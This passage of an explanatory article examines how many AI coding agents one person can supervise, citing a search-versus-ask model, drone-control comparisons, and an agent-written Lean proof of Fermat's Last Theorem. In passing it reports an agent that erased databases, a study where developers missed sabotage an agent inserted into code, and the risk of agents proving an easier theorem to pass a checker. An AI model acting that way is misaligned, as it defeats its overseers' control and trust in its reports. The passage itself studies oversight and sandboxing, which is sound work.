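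The researchers built a mathematical model of this choice. Let *p* be the chance that the records contain the answer, and *a* the chance that a single search finds it if it is there. After *k* failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is:

p × a × (1 − a)^k / (1 − p + p × (1 − a)^k)

If *p* is 0.6 and *a* is 0.5, the first search has a 30 per cent chance of success. Each failure makes it more likely that the answer isn't there, so the chance drops to 21 per cent for the second search, 14 for the third and 8 for the fourth, and eventually it is better to ask than to search again.

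An agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask early, since it can keep working while it waits. In the model, the best order for answering questions depends on all the questions in the queue, so ranking each one separately can't always produce it. In 864 simulated cases, the researchers' method for deciding when to ask and which question to answer first cut costs by an average of 18 to 31 per cent compared with three common rules.

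The study modeled human supervisors rather than testing them. It assumed that people always answer correctly and that an answer is no more burdensome when it is unrelated to the last one. Real developers have to remember what each agent is doing. Before trying ParallelPilot, 14 of its 16 testers had found switching between sessions mentally taxing, and 11 had missed changes in an agent's status. One developer interviewed earlier couldn't remember what they had told the first agent by the time they returned to it. These are self-reports, but they fit Olsen and Wood's account of context switching and MAUVE's finding that unnoticed problems can cause long waits.

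Agents can also interfere with one another, as aircraft did above the launch area at Fort Campbell. Fourteen of the 16 had experienced overlapping or conflicting edits. The fan-out equation leaves out such conflicts, so it will overestimate how many agents can usefully work on the same files.

### Where the comparison fails

Unlike an uninhabited aircraft, an AI agent that stops to ask a question doesn't run out of fuel or drift into a missile site. If nobody needs the work before morning, it can wait all night with little harm. MAUVE's penalties for waiting would therefore be too severe for many coding tasks. But an agent that keeps working can do lasting damage. Dhanorkar and colleagues mention an agent from the company Replit that erased databases.

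Mistakes may also trigger no warning. An overheating engine can set one off, but code can run smoothly and pass its tests while doing the wrong thing. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94 per cent failed to detect sabotage that an agent had inserted into the code. Even when monitoring software gave a warning, 56 per cent accepted the malicious code.

Checking an agent's work can take much longer than giving the order. An operator can reroute an aircraft in seconds and then see on the map whether it has turned, but a one-sentence request to a coding agent may produce thousands of lines of code. Long and colleagues cite estimates that agents write 140 to 200 lines a minute, while a person can carefully read 20 to 40. At those rates, 20 minutes of continuous writing would produce at least 2,800 lines, which would take 70 minutes or more to read. Agents spend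 much of their time on other tasks, such as searching and testing, but a five-minute review could still easily be too short.

### Dozens of agents and a proof checker

Software can sometimes do most of the checking. In August 2026, AI agents at Anthropic wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, and the agents wrote a version of it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step.

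One researcher, Tianyi Peng, directed dozens of agents for 11 days (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*). According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Peng's mathematical input was occasional high-level instructions, such as to finish a particular theorem soon. The agents wrote 13 million lines, which a person reading 40 lines a minute would need about 5,400 hours to read, or more than two and a half years of full-time work.

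Nobody had to read them all, because Lean checked the reasoning. But Lean doesn't check whether a correctly proved statement is the one people wanted. An agent could prove an easier theorem under the same name, or assume something it was supposed to prove. Another program therefore confirmed that the theorem matched the statement in Lean's main library of mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms and had no placeholders for missing steps. Xena's *FLT* (2026), a blog post by a mathematician who had been formalising a different proof of the theorem, describes the agents' proof as complete.

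Most work has no equivalent of Lean. Tests can confirm that the online checkout adds up a bill correctly, but someone has to decide whether customers may combine discounts. The Fermat project is therefore good evidence that one person can direct dozens of agents when software verifies their results, but much weaker evidence of how many agents a developer can supervise when each result needs human judgment.

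The agents still needed coordination, even with automatic checking. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of all the statements and shows which ones are ready to prove. The graph replaced much of the planning that a person would otherwise have done for each agent.

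In a later run, 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without a researcher steering them. One agent assigned work to the other 999, and they shared notes through a database. Their job was easier than the original team's because they began with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 results from the earlier proof. The fan-out equation can't give a meaningful limit for this run because the interaction time was zero.

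People set the safety limits beforehand. Each agent worked without internet access, and software checked every command and file edit before it took effect. Lean could verify the proof but not the safety of a command, so the agents' actions needed a separate check.
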